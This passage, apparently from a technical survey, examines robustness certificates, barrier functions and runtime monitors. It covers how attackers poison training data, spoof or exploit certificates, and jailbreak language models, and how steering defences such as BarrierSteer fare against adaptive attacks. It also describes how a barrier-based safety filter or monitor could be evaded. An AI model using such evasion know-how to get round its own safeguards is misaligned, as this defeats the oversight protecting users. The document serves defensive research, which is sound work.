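Statistical certificates can also address attackers who poison training data. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) treats training as the dynamical system. The state is the list of all the network's weights, each training update is one step, and the poisoned data are the disturbance. The weights are unsafe if poisoning has lowered the network's test accuracy by more than a chosen amount. If a barrier function satisfied its three conditions for every change of size up to δ to the training examples, no such poisoning could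 lower the final network's test accuracy by more than that amount.

Nobody can check those conditions over millions of weights, so Taheri and colleagues sample. They train the network thousands of times on data with different amounts of poison, fit a neural barrier function to the initial and final weights, and test it on a fresh set of training runs. Because the barrier is already fixed and only its margin, a single number, remains to be adjusted, the simple 9.2/n bound applies at 99.99% confidence.

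A small network that classifies handwritten digits was certified to be at least 90% accurate with changes of up to 0.13 per pixel to every training image. In the study's own poisoned training runs, the highest level of change that passed was 0.14. With 1,800 fresh runs, the bound on the failure rate was 0.5%. Each sample is a complete training run, so fewer samples are practical for larger networks and the bounds are weaker. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 200 fresh runs gave a bound of 4.5%.

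Taheri and colleagues' theorem covers every poisoning up to size δ, whatever the attack strategy. They describe the whole framework as independent of the attack strategy, but the test depends on it. In each experiment on poisoned training data, the poison came from one of three known attack methods, so the 0.5% is a share of runs produced by that method. Under a new attack, that share may be far higher or lower. An attacker who uses the same method can also prepare many poisoned data sets, train on each one privately and release the worst. The bound kε reaches 1 after 200 tries. The algorithm may also test several radii on the same fresh runs, which strictly speaking multiplies the 0.01% chance of a wrong bound by the number of radii tested.

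*Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, 2026) also accounts for the randomness of training. Its time-varying certificate must be at most 1 − ρ at the start and at least 1 for unsafe final weights, and its expected value must not rise at any step under any poisoning within the radius. The final weights are then safe with probability at least ρ. This is the supermartingale argument, correctly taking the maximum over the attacker's choices. But Taheri and Zamani also check their conditions on sampled scenarios, so their test does not take the maximum that the theorem requires.

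### Two years without an attack

A failed search for counterexamples doesn't come with a probability, and its strength as evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a counterexample if one existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the notch at x = 0.9 from the earlier example exists. A search from 100 random starting points would miss it 79% of the time, so finding nothing lowers that chance only to 44%. Finding nothing from 2,000 points lowers it to below 1%. If the notch might be much narrower, neither result is much evidence against it.

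Cryptography relies heavily on this kind of evidence, because for most schemes nobody can prove that breaking them is hard. HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years before an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

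Experts had come close to finding the attack. In *HAWK* (2025), van Gent and Pulles proved that anyone who knew a kind of hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematics could halve the scheme's security, measured in bits. They wrote that their work "does not affect the security of HAWK", because nobody then knew of a usable symmetry, but the model found one. For HAWK-256, a small version published as a challenge, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack takes under four hours on a 96-core server. The full-size versions are still impractical to break, but the fixes would have made HAWK uncompetitive, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published.

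The attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's assessment, attributes it to a more thorough use of known tools and argues that too few people have studied such problems for anyone to be sure no good attacks remain. So the two years of review was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Even the same searcher can fail and then succeed. Two copies of the model investigated the key idea behind the HAWK attack, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. In a separate project on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, the model at first insisted that there was nothing left to find. After a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas, it made the best attack on a weakened, seven-round version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. (The full cipher has ten rounds or more and is not affected.)

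A learned certificate that has passed only a gradient search is in the same position as HAWK before July 2026. The certificate's inequalities may well hold everywhere, but the evidence for that weakens whenever attackers find better search methods, so someone has to repeat the search with those methods.

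## What lies outside a valid certificate

Suppose that the inequalities hold everywhere in the declared set, the verifier is sound and the program matches the proof. An attacker can't win inside the theorem, so a sensible attacker looks for something that the theorem leaves out. A certificate's coverage has four parts: the states, the dynamics, the attacker's powers and the harms to which it applies. Each part has an edge, as the vehicle's certificate 1 − |x| shows:

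| Part | What the certificate covers | An attack outside it |
|---|---|---|
| States | any drift up to 1 | drag the vehicle to a drift of 1.2 before the controller starts |
| Dynamics | a controller that halves the drift | pour oil on the road, so that steering corrects less |
| Attacker powers | pushes of up to 0.5 per step | falsify the position that the controller reads |
| Harms | leaving the lane | put an obstacle in the lane |

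A designer can loosen one limit by tightening another. If each step multiplies the drift by a factor a and the largest push is p, the same certificate works whenever a + p ≤ 1. Allowing for slipperier roads therefore leaves less room for strong pushes, and vice versa.

### Proving safety for a whole set of dynamics

Most learned certificates come with a proof for one exact model. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) gives a proof that covers every system whose next state differs from the model's prediction by at most δ. The error can change from step to step, so the proof still holds if an attacker chooses it within that bound.

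Like the docking certificate of Mandal and colleagues, their V must fall by at least ε at every step until the system reaches its goal. The robust version requires this fall for every state y within δ of the predicted next state:

V(x) − V(y) ≥ ε.

One way to guarantee that V still falls when the predicted state is wrong uses the Lipschitz constant L, the most that V can change per unit of distance. If V falls by at least ε₀ on the way to the predicted state, an error of size δ can undo at most Lδ of that fall, so V still falls if δ is below ε₀/L. Scaling V up doesn't raise this limit, because ε₀ and L grow by the same factor.

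For the vehicle, take V(x) = |x|, which has L = 1, and let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.2. Outside the goal, each step without a push lowers V by more than 0.1, so the vehicle still reaches the goal if all pushes stay within some fixed bound below 0.1. If the bound is exactly 0.1, an attacker who always pushes outwards with full force can move the vehicle from 0.8 to 0.5, 0.35, 0.275 and so on, approaching 0.2 but never reaching it. The vehicle stays in the lane even under pushes five times as large.

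Wang and colleagues tried three ways to train for robustness. One searches for the worst y near each predicted state and trains on it. Another adds Lδ to the fall that training demands. The third penalizes V if an upper bound on L exceeds a chosen limit. After training, Marabou looked for the largest δ at which it could still prove the conditions:

| Training | Pendulum, first result | Pendulum, mean of five | Docking, first result | Docking, mean of five |
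|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Worst next state | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |
| Lδ added | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Limit on L | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |

The headline gain of "up to 4.6 times" comes from the first pendulum result, in which ordinary training did unusually badly. Averaged over five trials, the best gain on either system is slightly under 2 times.

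The Lipschitz argument also has a gap, because Wang and colleagues set V by hand to 1.2 at unsafe states. V can therefore jump at the edge of the unsafe region, and a bound on the network's slope doesn't limit that jump. The values in the table don't rely on that argument, since Marabou checked the robust conditions directly.

In the simulations, the ordinarily trained docking controllers succeeded every time with random errors of up to 0.05, but only 34% of the time when an attacker chose errors of the same size. The attacker used the certificate to choose errors that moved each next state towards higher values of V. Controllers trained with a limit on L succeeded 83% of the time under the same kind of attack. Some of that improvement may come from their certificates being less useful to the attacker, because each attack used its target's own certificate.

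Robustness made training harder. With a limit of 1 on L, the docking certificate passed its check after three rounds, but with a limit of 0.8, training hadn't converged after 12 hours. The starting regions were fixed in advance, so the experiments don't show whether robustness also shrinks the region a certificate can cover.

An attacker who can push a system can shrink its set of safe starting states. In the system x(t+1) = x(t)² + d(t), for example, where d(t) is the attacker's push, every start strictly between −1 and 1 converges to zero if there are no pushes. With pushes of up to 0.16, the attacker can hold the state at 0.8 forever, because 0.8² + 0.16 = 0.8, and can drive any start above 0.8 to infinity. With pushes of up to 0.25, the limit falls to 0.5. If the pushes can be any larger, no start is safe.

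### Checking only the states ahead

A full proof spends most of its effort on states that the system will never visit. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the certificate while the system runs. At each observation, their monitor does the following:

1. It computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a short horizon, given the limits on the control inputs.
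2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for now, whether or not the certificate is valid.
3. Otherwise, the monitor verifies the certificate's conditions on the part of the safe set's edge that lies in the region.
4. If a condition fails, the monitor gives a warning or hands control to a backup controller.

The monitor needs no access to the main controller, but it has to look far enough ahead. If observations come every 0.1 seconds and stopping takes 2 seconds, the region must cover 2.2 seconds, because one interval passes while the check runs and another passes before the next result is ready.

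Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a six-variable system in which one satellite approaches another. For a barrier function with eight layers of 16 neurons, a conventional verifier had not returned a result after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a horizon of 20 seconds. It found a violation on 5 of 323 trajectories with a 4-second horizon and on 164 with a 20-second horizon. A short horizon misses most of the certificate's faults, but it can still be long enough to stop the satellite in time.

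The guarantee requires every check to finish before the next observation, so a short average check time isn't enough. Checks take longer near the edge of the safe set, where the region being checked contains more pieces of the network. An attacker who steers the system there slows the monitor when the backup controller has the least room to keep the system safe. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the backup may then act too late.

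A failed check doesn't mean the system is in danger, because the checked region includes states the system may never reach. An attacker who knows where the certificate fails can therefore approach that place repeatedly to trigger the backup. A satellite may only miss a docking as a result, but an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash. The backup controller also needs its own proof covering every state in which it may take over.

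The monitor's predictions still come from a model, so they can be wrong if the model is wrong. The betting monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* observes the real system's behaviour instead, but it may miss a violation.

### Certificates for single images

Much of the research on attackers who exploit certificates concerns image classifiers. A typical certificate for a classifier gives a radius r around one image and guarantees that the classifier assigns the same label to every image within that distance. These certificates don't cover trajectories, since the attacker makes only one change and the classifier labels only the resulting image.

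The guarantee depends on how one measures distance. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so many tiny changes can add up to a large distance.

Randomized smoothing is a common way to certify an ℓ2 radius. The classifier labels many copies of the image, each with random noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and the most common label wins. If the winner's share is at least p₁ and the runner-up's is at most p₂, the radius is

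r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, r is about 0.64. This is a statistical certificate, but the defender draws the noise, so an attacker can't choose the samples.

### A wrong label with a strong certificate

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built an attack designed to produce both a wrong label and a large certified radius. It searches for a change that makes the classifier give nearly all the noisy copies of the image the same wrong label. The change may be larger than the certified radius, but it must be smooth and keep the colours balanced so that a person sees nothing odd. Many such changes look like soft shadows.

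On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.47 for natural images and 0.65 for attack images, which the classifier mislabelled. The attack images also had larger average radii at the other three noise levels. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, their average radius was only slightly larger at the lowest noise level (0.31 against 0.30) and much smaller at the other two. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked classifiers with ℓ∞ certificates based on interval bounds. In one group of eight networks, 29% of natural images got a correct label with a certificate, while 33% of attack images got a wrong label with one.

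The certificates that Ghiasi and colleagues call "spoofed" are all true. Each one correctly guarantees that images near the attack image get the same label as the attack image. It doesn't guarantee that the label is right or that nobody has altered the image.

The original image's certificate is also true. The two certified balls can't overlap, because any image in both would need two labels. An original with radius 0.47 and a mislabelled copy with radius 0.65 must therefore be more than 1.12 apart. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so shifting each by only about 2% of the brightness range moves the image that far. The theorem still holds, but the attacker has moved the image outside the theorem's perturbation set without anyone noticing.

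### Certificates as a guide for attackers

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses certificates to find smaller attacks. The label can't change within the certified radius, so the attack jumps straight past it, in the direction that most weakens the classifier's preference for the correct label. Once the attack reaches an image with a wrong label, that image has a certified radius too. The attacker can then move back towards the original by almost that distance, certain that the label will stay wrong.

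Suppose the original is at 0 on a line, the label changes at 1, and each certificate reaches 80% of the way to that boundary. The first radius is 0.8. The attacker jumps 1.5 times that far, to 1.2, where the label is wrong and the radius is 0.16. The attacker then moves back almost to 1.04, where the radius is about 0.032, and then almost to 1.008. With three certificates, the attacker has found a change within 1% of the smallest one that changes the label.

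According to Cullen and colleagues, the attack found the smallest adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks, and the median change was more than 10% smaller. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the median was 0.83, against 0.92 for projected gradient descent. Results on ImageNet were more mixed. The new attack was about ten times faster and its successful changes were smaller, but it succeeded on only 63% of images at σ = 0.5, against 82% for projected gradient descent. (The medians include only successful attacks, so they don't compare the same images.)

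None of this breaks a certificate. On CIFAR-10, the successful changes were on average 56% larger than the certified radius, and a valid certificate doesn't cover changes of that size. The defender is still worse off, because the attacker now knows where to search.

Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only labels and keeping secret both the radii and the label shares from which an attacker could recompute them. Secrecy adds no protection inside the radius. It makes attacks beyond the radius harder, though an attacker can still train a copy of the classifier.

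### Whether certified robustness amounts to security

Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the broader argument that certified robustness does not yet imply security. It has five premises:

1. A certificate describes the neighbourhood of the image that the classifier receives. It can't tell whether an attacker has already altered that image.
2. A certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is right. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything can certify every input at any radius.
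3. A certificate in one measure of distance may be worth little in another.
4. Real attackers don't have to keep to the chosen distance or radius.
5. People who hear that a system is "guaranteed" may trust it too much and neglect other protections. *Et Tu Certifications* had already warned of this "false sense of security".

The first three premises are mathematical. As an example of the third, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, and changing each one by one brightness level out of 255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5. An ℓ2 certificate with radius 0.64 doesn't cover even this nearly invisible change.

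Researchers partly address the problem of the constant classifier by reporting certified accuracy, which is usually the
share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies. With ten equally common classes, the constant classifier scores 10%. But certified accuracy can be measured only on images whose correct labels are known, and nobody has those labels for the new images a deployed classifier certifies.

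Barrier functions don't have this weakness. The constant function B = 1 also satisfies the condition on the next state everywhere, but it fails condition 2, which requires B to be negative at unsafe states. A robustness certificate has no counterpart to condition 2 because it doesn't specify which answers would be harmful.

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) give the best defense of certifying resistance to small changes. They treat this resistance as a minimum requirement. If invisible noise can change a classifier's answer, the classifier is open to a weak attacker, and a stronger one can use the same noise. They also argue that nobody can formalize which images look alike to a person, so a proof needs some simpler measure of distance.

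The case for certificates over ordinary testing is that tests cover only the attacks known at the time. Researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that others then broke with better attacks. When a certificate is valid, no attack can succeed within its radius, including attacks developed later. The classifier can also return no answer when it can't produce a certificate.

Mangal and colleagues add that a more robust component can make a whole system safer. Suppose the vehicle steers by −0.5 times the drift its camera measures. If a certificate limits the measurement error to 0.2 for every permitted change to the image, the error moves the next state by at most 0.1. The barrier function 1 − |x| then still guarantees safety against pushes of up to 0.4. The camera's certificate becomes one premise of a proof that the vehicle's trajectories avoid a specified harm.

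The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. *Position* presents certificates as promising for high-stakes systems if research can close the gaps, and meeting a minimum requirement does not guarantee security. In practice, the two sides differ over the fourth premise. The certificate provides real protection if something outside the classifier limits the attacker to small changes, but very little if strangers can upload any image they like.

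### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious response is to include a model of the outside world in the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

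The proposal has the same structure as a safety certificate. For the vehicle, the world model is the equation with its permitted pushes, and the specification is |x| ≤ 1. The proposal's examples are larger in scale and include household robots and medical diagnosis.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part:

| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
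| World model | trained black-box simulator | causal models that experts have audited | model proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification | judges' intuitions | handwritten rules for limited properties | everything that people want, in every context |
| Verifier | improvised tests | automated search for failures | sound bound on the probability of failure |

Strength in one part of a safety argument can't make up for weakness in another. For example, even a flawless proof about a black-box simulator applies only to the simulator, not to the real system it represents.

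Specifications are easiest to write for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

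A simpler measure of harm may work in ordinary use but fail once a system optimizes against it. This is Goodhart's law, and it applies to an attacker as much as to the AI system.

### Whether anyone can model an open world

Critics doubt the world model most of all. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. One reply to the essay is that physicists do have a complete formal account of the laws that govern everyday matter, but this is a weak answer here. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that even a perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

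Dickson compares the proposal with the models that structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances in buildings and bridges. Those models are useful though incomplete, which supports the proposal. But an attacker would search for a bridge's weakest joint, which wind and traffic don't do.

In reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound accounts for model error, but it can become weak over many steps. With ε = 0.001, it is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. An attacker who can steer the system towards the model's errors also makes ε much harder to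 justify.

They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might try. The system's own model may also be inside a network that nobody can audit.

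Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most convincing of the three. Explicit assumptions can still be false, but other people can examine them, and a monitor can test some of them while the system runs.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of possible behaviours, without assigning them probabilities, and proving safety for all of them. The discussion around *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's authors, includes a challenge to explain how one would build such a set for human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. A set of every possible behaviour is certain to include what people actually do, but it makes most useful proofs impossible, just as no barrier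 function can keep the vehicle in its lane if a push can have any size. A smaller set might leave out a reaction that a manipulative system relies on.

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over the labour of writing proofs. Machine-written proofs of software libraries show that it can, and by 2026 this part of the proposal looked much more practical. Building the world model hasn't become easier in the same way. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) holds that the gap between simulation and reality can never be fully closed. It also warns that realistic predictions can lead operators to rely on a model even when it is wrong, and that making the model easier to interpret won't solve this.

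Yu (2026) concludes in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate prediction alone doesn't make a world model safe. One reason is that optimization can select the model's errors. Suppose a model is right about 99.9% of 10,000 plans, and a planner picks the plan with the best predicted result. If the model overrates one of the ten remaining plans enough to rank it first, the planner will choose it. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model is right about the chosen plan, just as tests on random inputs are a poor guide to how a model handles inputs an attacker chooses.

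*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn models simple enough to analyse formally, measure how much these models simplify reality, and correct deviations as they appear. The paper is a research vision, with early results cited for several components. The approach could help when the world changes gradually, but an agent can correct a deviation only after observing it, and an attacker may need only one deviation to cause a failure.

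The proposal is more promising where a designer can leave most of the open world out of the model. To certify that a DNA synthesizer won't make any sequence on a fixed list of banned ones, a designer has to model the machine's hardware and software, but not the people who place orders. Someone still has to write the list, and an attacker will look for a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

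## Barrier functions on a language model's hidden states

Nobody has a mathematical model of how a chatbot's answers affect the people who read them. Some researchers therefore apply barrier functions to something easier to describe, such as the text itself or the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes as it writes. They hope that harmful answers come from a recognizable region of those states and that a controller can keep the model out of it.

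### Text generation as a dynamical system

A language model writes one token at a time, and each of its layers produces a hidden state, also called an activation, for every token. At any one layer, the activation h is a vector with 1,536 dimensions in Qwen2-1.5B and 4,096 in Llama2-7B, and it changes from token to token. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) treats this sequence of activations as a trajectory. Its method, BarrierSteer, uses a classifier trained to separate safe from unsafe activations as the barrier function b. An activation counts as safe when b(h) ≥ 0, and BarrierSteer edits it when b(h) is negative.

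Because the method can edit the activation, it uses a control barrier function. An ordinary barrier function must satisfy its inequality under a fixed controller, while a control barrier function requires only that some input u satisfy it at each state. A filter searches for such an input while the system runs. In continuous time, the inequality is ∇b(h)·dh/dt ≥ −αb(h), and for a control barrier function dh/dt depends on u.

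One layer's activation isn't a complete state in the control-theory sense, because the next activation also depends on the rest of the text. *DNAlign* (2026), another control method for language models, includes the model's contextual memory in the state, but BarrierSteer doesn't.

### How BarrierSteer learns and steers

The training data start with 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test of resistance to attacks. Nine attack methods turn each request into a prompt designed to get past the model's refusals. The model answers, a second model labels the whole answer safe or unsafe, and every token's activation at layer 20 gets that label. This gives about 2.75 million labelled activations per model. Tran and colleagues argue that copying the label is reasonable because an activation reflects the request and all the text so far, not just the current token. But if an answer turns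 harmful only in its last sentence, the activations before that sentence are also labelled unsafe.

Four small networks, b₁ to b₄, then learn from these activations. The penalties are:

- for a safe activation, the sum of max(0, −bₖ(h)) over all four networks;
- for an unsafe activation, max(0, minₖ bₖ(h) + ε).

A safe activation should therefore satisfy all four constraints, and an unsafe one should violate at least one of them by a margin ε. Barrier training usually includes a third penalty, on the next state. BarrierSteer omits it and relies on steering to enforce the next-state condition.

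To steer with several constraints at once, the method merges them into a smooth minimum:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(Σ e^(−κbₖ(h))).

If two barriers have values 0.1 and 0.5 and κ is 10, B is about 0.098. B never exceeds the smallest bₖ, so B ≥ 0 guarantees that every constraint holds.

While the model writes, each token goes through four steps:

1. Compute the activation hₜ. If every bₖ(hₜ) is at least 0, leave it alone.
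2. Otherwise, compute v = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, the move that the model made by itself.
3. Find the move u closest to v that satisfies ∇B(hₜ)·u + αB(hₜ) ≥ 0.
4. Replace hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u and let the remaining layers continue from there.

Step 3 is a quadratic program, which minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints. With a single constraint the solution is a formula, and the edited activation is

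hₜ + λ∇B(hₜ), with λ = max(0, −(∇B(hₜ)·v + αB(hₜ))/‖∇B(hₜ)‖²).

The edit pushes the activation in the direction that increases B fastest, and a larger α makes the push stronger. The formula makes steering fast, at 2.4 milliseconds per steered token.

### The linear predecessor

BarrierSteer builds on SaP (Safety Polytope), a method from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025). SaP converts the activation into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then learns linear constraints on those features. The safe region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If an activation falls outside it, SaP uses a few steps of gradient descent to look for a nearby one that satisfies the constraints. Some of the sides specialized without being trained to, including one that responds strongly to kidnapping.

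In the original tests, SaP cut the average success rate of nine attacks from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. But the steered Ministral-8B often produced incoherent text under attack, which also counts as a failed attack.

Chen and colleagues also found that a more accurate classifier isn't necessarily better for steering. On Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural network classified 97% of test activations correctly and the polytope only 91%, but steering with the polytope gave the better defence. One possible reason is that steering optimizes against the classifier. It searches for a small change that turns an "unsafe" score into a "safe" one, as attackers do to fool image classifiers, and that change may not improve the text.

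### What BarrierSteer achieved

Tran and colleagues tested both methods on 80 harmful requests that were not in the training data. They used the same nine attack methods as in training, plus an adaptive attack that they had kept out of it. The numbers are the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Nine attacks, no defence | Nine attacks, SaP | Nine attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, SaP | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
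|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 67 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 76 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 63 | 25 |

SaP did much worse here on Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B than in the paper that introduced it. Tran and colleagues suggest that some earlier tests included requests that also appeared in training. If so, the linear constraints were partly fitted to particular requests rather than to harm in general.

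BarrierSteer almost eliminated the nine familiar attacks, but the adaptive results are uneven. The 53% for Gemma-2-9B has a standard deviation of 23 points across runs, and at six other steering strengths the rate was between 64% and 73%, so the method may give this model no real protection against that attack. The paper gives the steering strength for the main results as α = 0.01, but the numbers for every model except Qwen2-1.5B match the appendix results for α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, slightly more often than with no defence. On Llama2-7B the defence did work, but so did simply adding a reminder to be responsible to the prompt, which also cut the rate to 2%. (The reminder made the model refuse 68% of harmless requests, against 43% with BarrierSteer and 42% with no defence.)

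Steering hardly affected three of the models' scores on general knowledge and school mathematics, but Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Stronger steering stopped more adaptive attacks on Qwen2-1.5B but made it much less useful. At α = 1, only 3% of adaptive attacks succeeded, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests.

In a separate experiment, Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers for 14 kinds of harm and merged them. The merged barrier reduced the rate of harmful answers from Qwen2-1.5B from 22.8% to 0.9%, while a single barrier reduced it to 4.7% on average. The merged barrier used κ = 0.01, which puts the smooth minimum B far below the true minimum. If all 14 barriers had the value 10, B would be 10 − ln(14)/0.01, or about −254, and Step 3 would then require a huge push. With κ = 50, where B stays close to the true minimum, the harmful rate was 7.6%. Tran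 and colleagues say a small κ works better because it takes more of the constraints into account, but the extra push could also be responsible. They report no usefulness scores for this experiment, so it's hard to tell how the push affected ordinary answers.

Tran and colleagues describe no attack that uses the barrier's values or gradients. Their adaptive attack does optimize against the defended model, since it searches for prompts while the steering is running, but they leave attacks that optimize over prompts and steering together to future work. An attacker who targeted the barrier could search for prompts that lead to a harmful answer while every bₖ stays nonnegative. Steering does nothing in that case, so the model would be effectively undefended.

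### Barriers on text and on conversations

A barrier can also apply to a model's text output. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) places a filter between Llama 3 and its output, and uses a separate text classifier as the barrier. A later version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), compares this filtering to a vehicle changing course to avoid an obstacle.

The discrete-time condition from control theory fits this setting well because the state is the whole text, and adding a token gives the next state exactly. Suppose the text so far has a score of 0.2 and each new token must keep at least half of the current score. If three candidate tokens would give scores of 0.15, 0.05 and −0.1, the filter permits only the first. As long as the filter always finds a permitted token, by induction, the score never becomes negative.

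The guarantee holds, but only for the classifier's score, so an attacker can look for harmful text that the classifier scores as safe. The classifier has to judge sentences before they are finished. The filter can also reach a point where every likely token breaks the rule. A designer could avoid this by always letting the model stop, provided that stopping never lowers the score too much.

For attacks spread over a conversation, the natural step is a whole turn. An attacker might first ask about heist films, then about their plots, and finally for a plan. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, train a network to predict how a hidden state x changes after each user message. A second network gives a danger score D(x, u) to the next message u. Their barrier is

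φ(x) = max over u of D(x, u) + η,

where η is a safety margin and φ < 0 means safe (the opposite sign to B). The maximum covers every reasonable message that an attacker could send at that point. Their theorem requires φ to be negative now and after any such message, which is the right form for an optimizing adversary.

Computing that maximum over all messages is difficult, so Hu and colleagues assume for training that the messages in their recorded attacks are the worst possible ones. According to *TRACE* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, those recordings come from four attack frameworks aimed at GPT-3.5-turbo. A new kind of attack can easily violate the assumption, a weakness shared by the certificates against data poisoning. The predicted state may also be wrong, because a language model's real memory is the whole conversation and x is a learned summary of it.

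### Almost any function qualifies

BarrierSteer's theory assumes that the controller can move the activation in any direction and at any speed, so that dh/dt = u. Under this assumption the barrier condition is very easy to satisfy. Wherever the slope ∇b isn't zero, the input

u = −αb(h)∇b(h)/‖∇b(h)‖²

gives ∇b·u = −αb, which is exactly what the condition requires. Where the slope is zero, the condition holds as long as b ≥ 0. Any smooth function is therefore a control barrier function if its slope never vanishes where the function is negative. The first number in the activation, b(h) = h₁, qualifies, even though it may have nothing to do with harm.

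A barrier function for a vehicle is hard to find because steering and brakes have limits. Proving the barrier inequality shows that the brakes can stop the vehicle in time. If a controller can set a language model's hidden state to any value, proving the inequality shows almost nothing about the system, and safety depends entirely on whether the classifier correctly identifies harm.

Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, reach a similar conclusion with a much weaker controller. They model the language model in continuous time and control only its first token, which influences all the later ones. They prove that, in this setup, any function satisfying mild assumptions is a control barrier function. According to the survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a toxicity classifier qualifies for almost every choice of the model's weights.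 The result shows how much one token can control, but not whether the classifier detects toxicity accurately.

A guarantee that holds for "almost every" choice of weights also gives limited protection against an attacker. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, point out that the result holds separately for each fixed state, and that the weights for which it fails can differ from state to state. If a method fails only when the state x equals the weight w, then almost every w works for a given x, but every w still has a failing state, x = w. An attacker picks the state after the developer has fixed the weights. A guarantee for a particular model therefore requires checking the condition at every state that the certificate covers.

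### A legal step out of the safe set

The theory also assumes that the controller can adjust its direction continuously, whereas a language model's hidden state jumps with each token. For example, if B = 1 − h₁² − h₂², the safe set is the disc of radius 1. At the point (1, 0) on its edge, B is 0 and its gradient is (−2, 0), so the move u = (0, 1) satisfies the barrier condition ∇B·u + αB ≥ 0. But the move ends at (1, 1), which is outside the safe set because B = −1 there.

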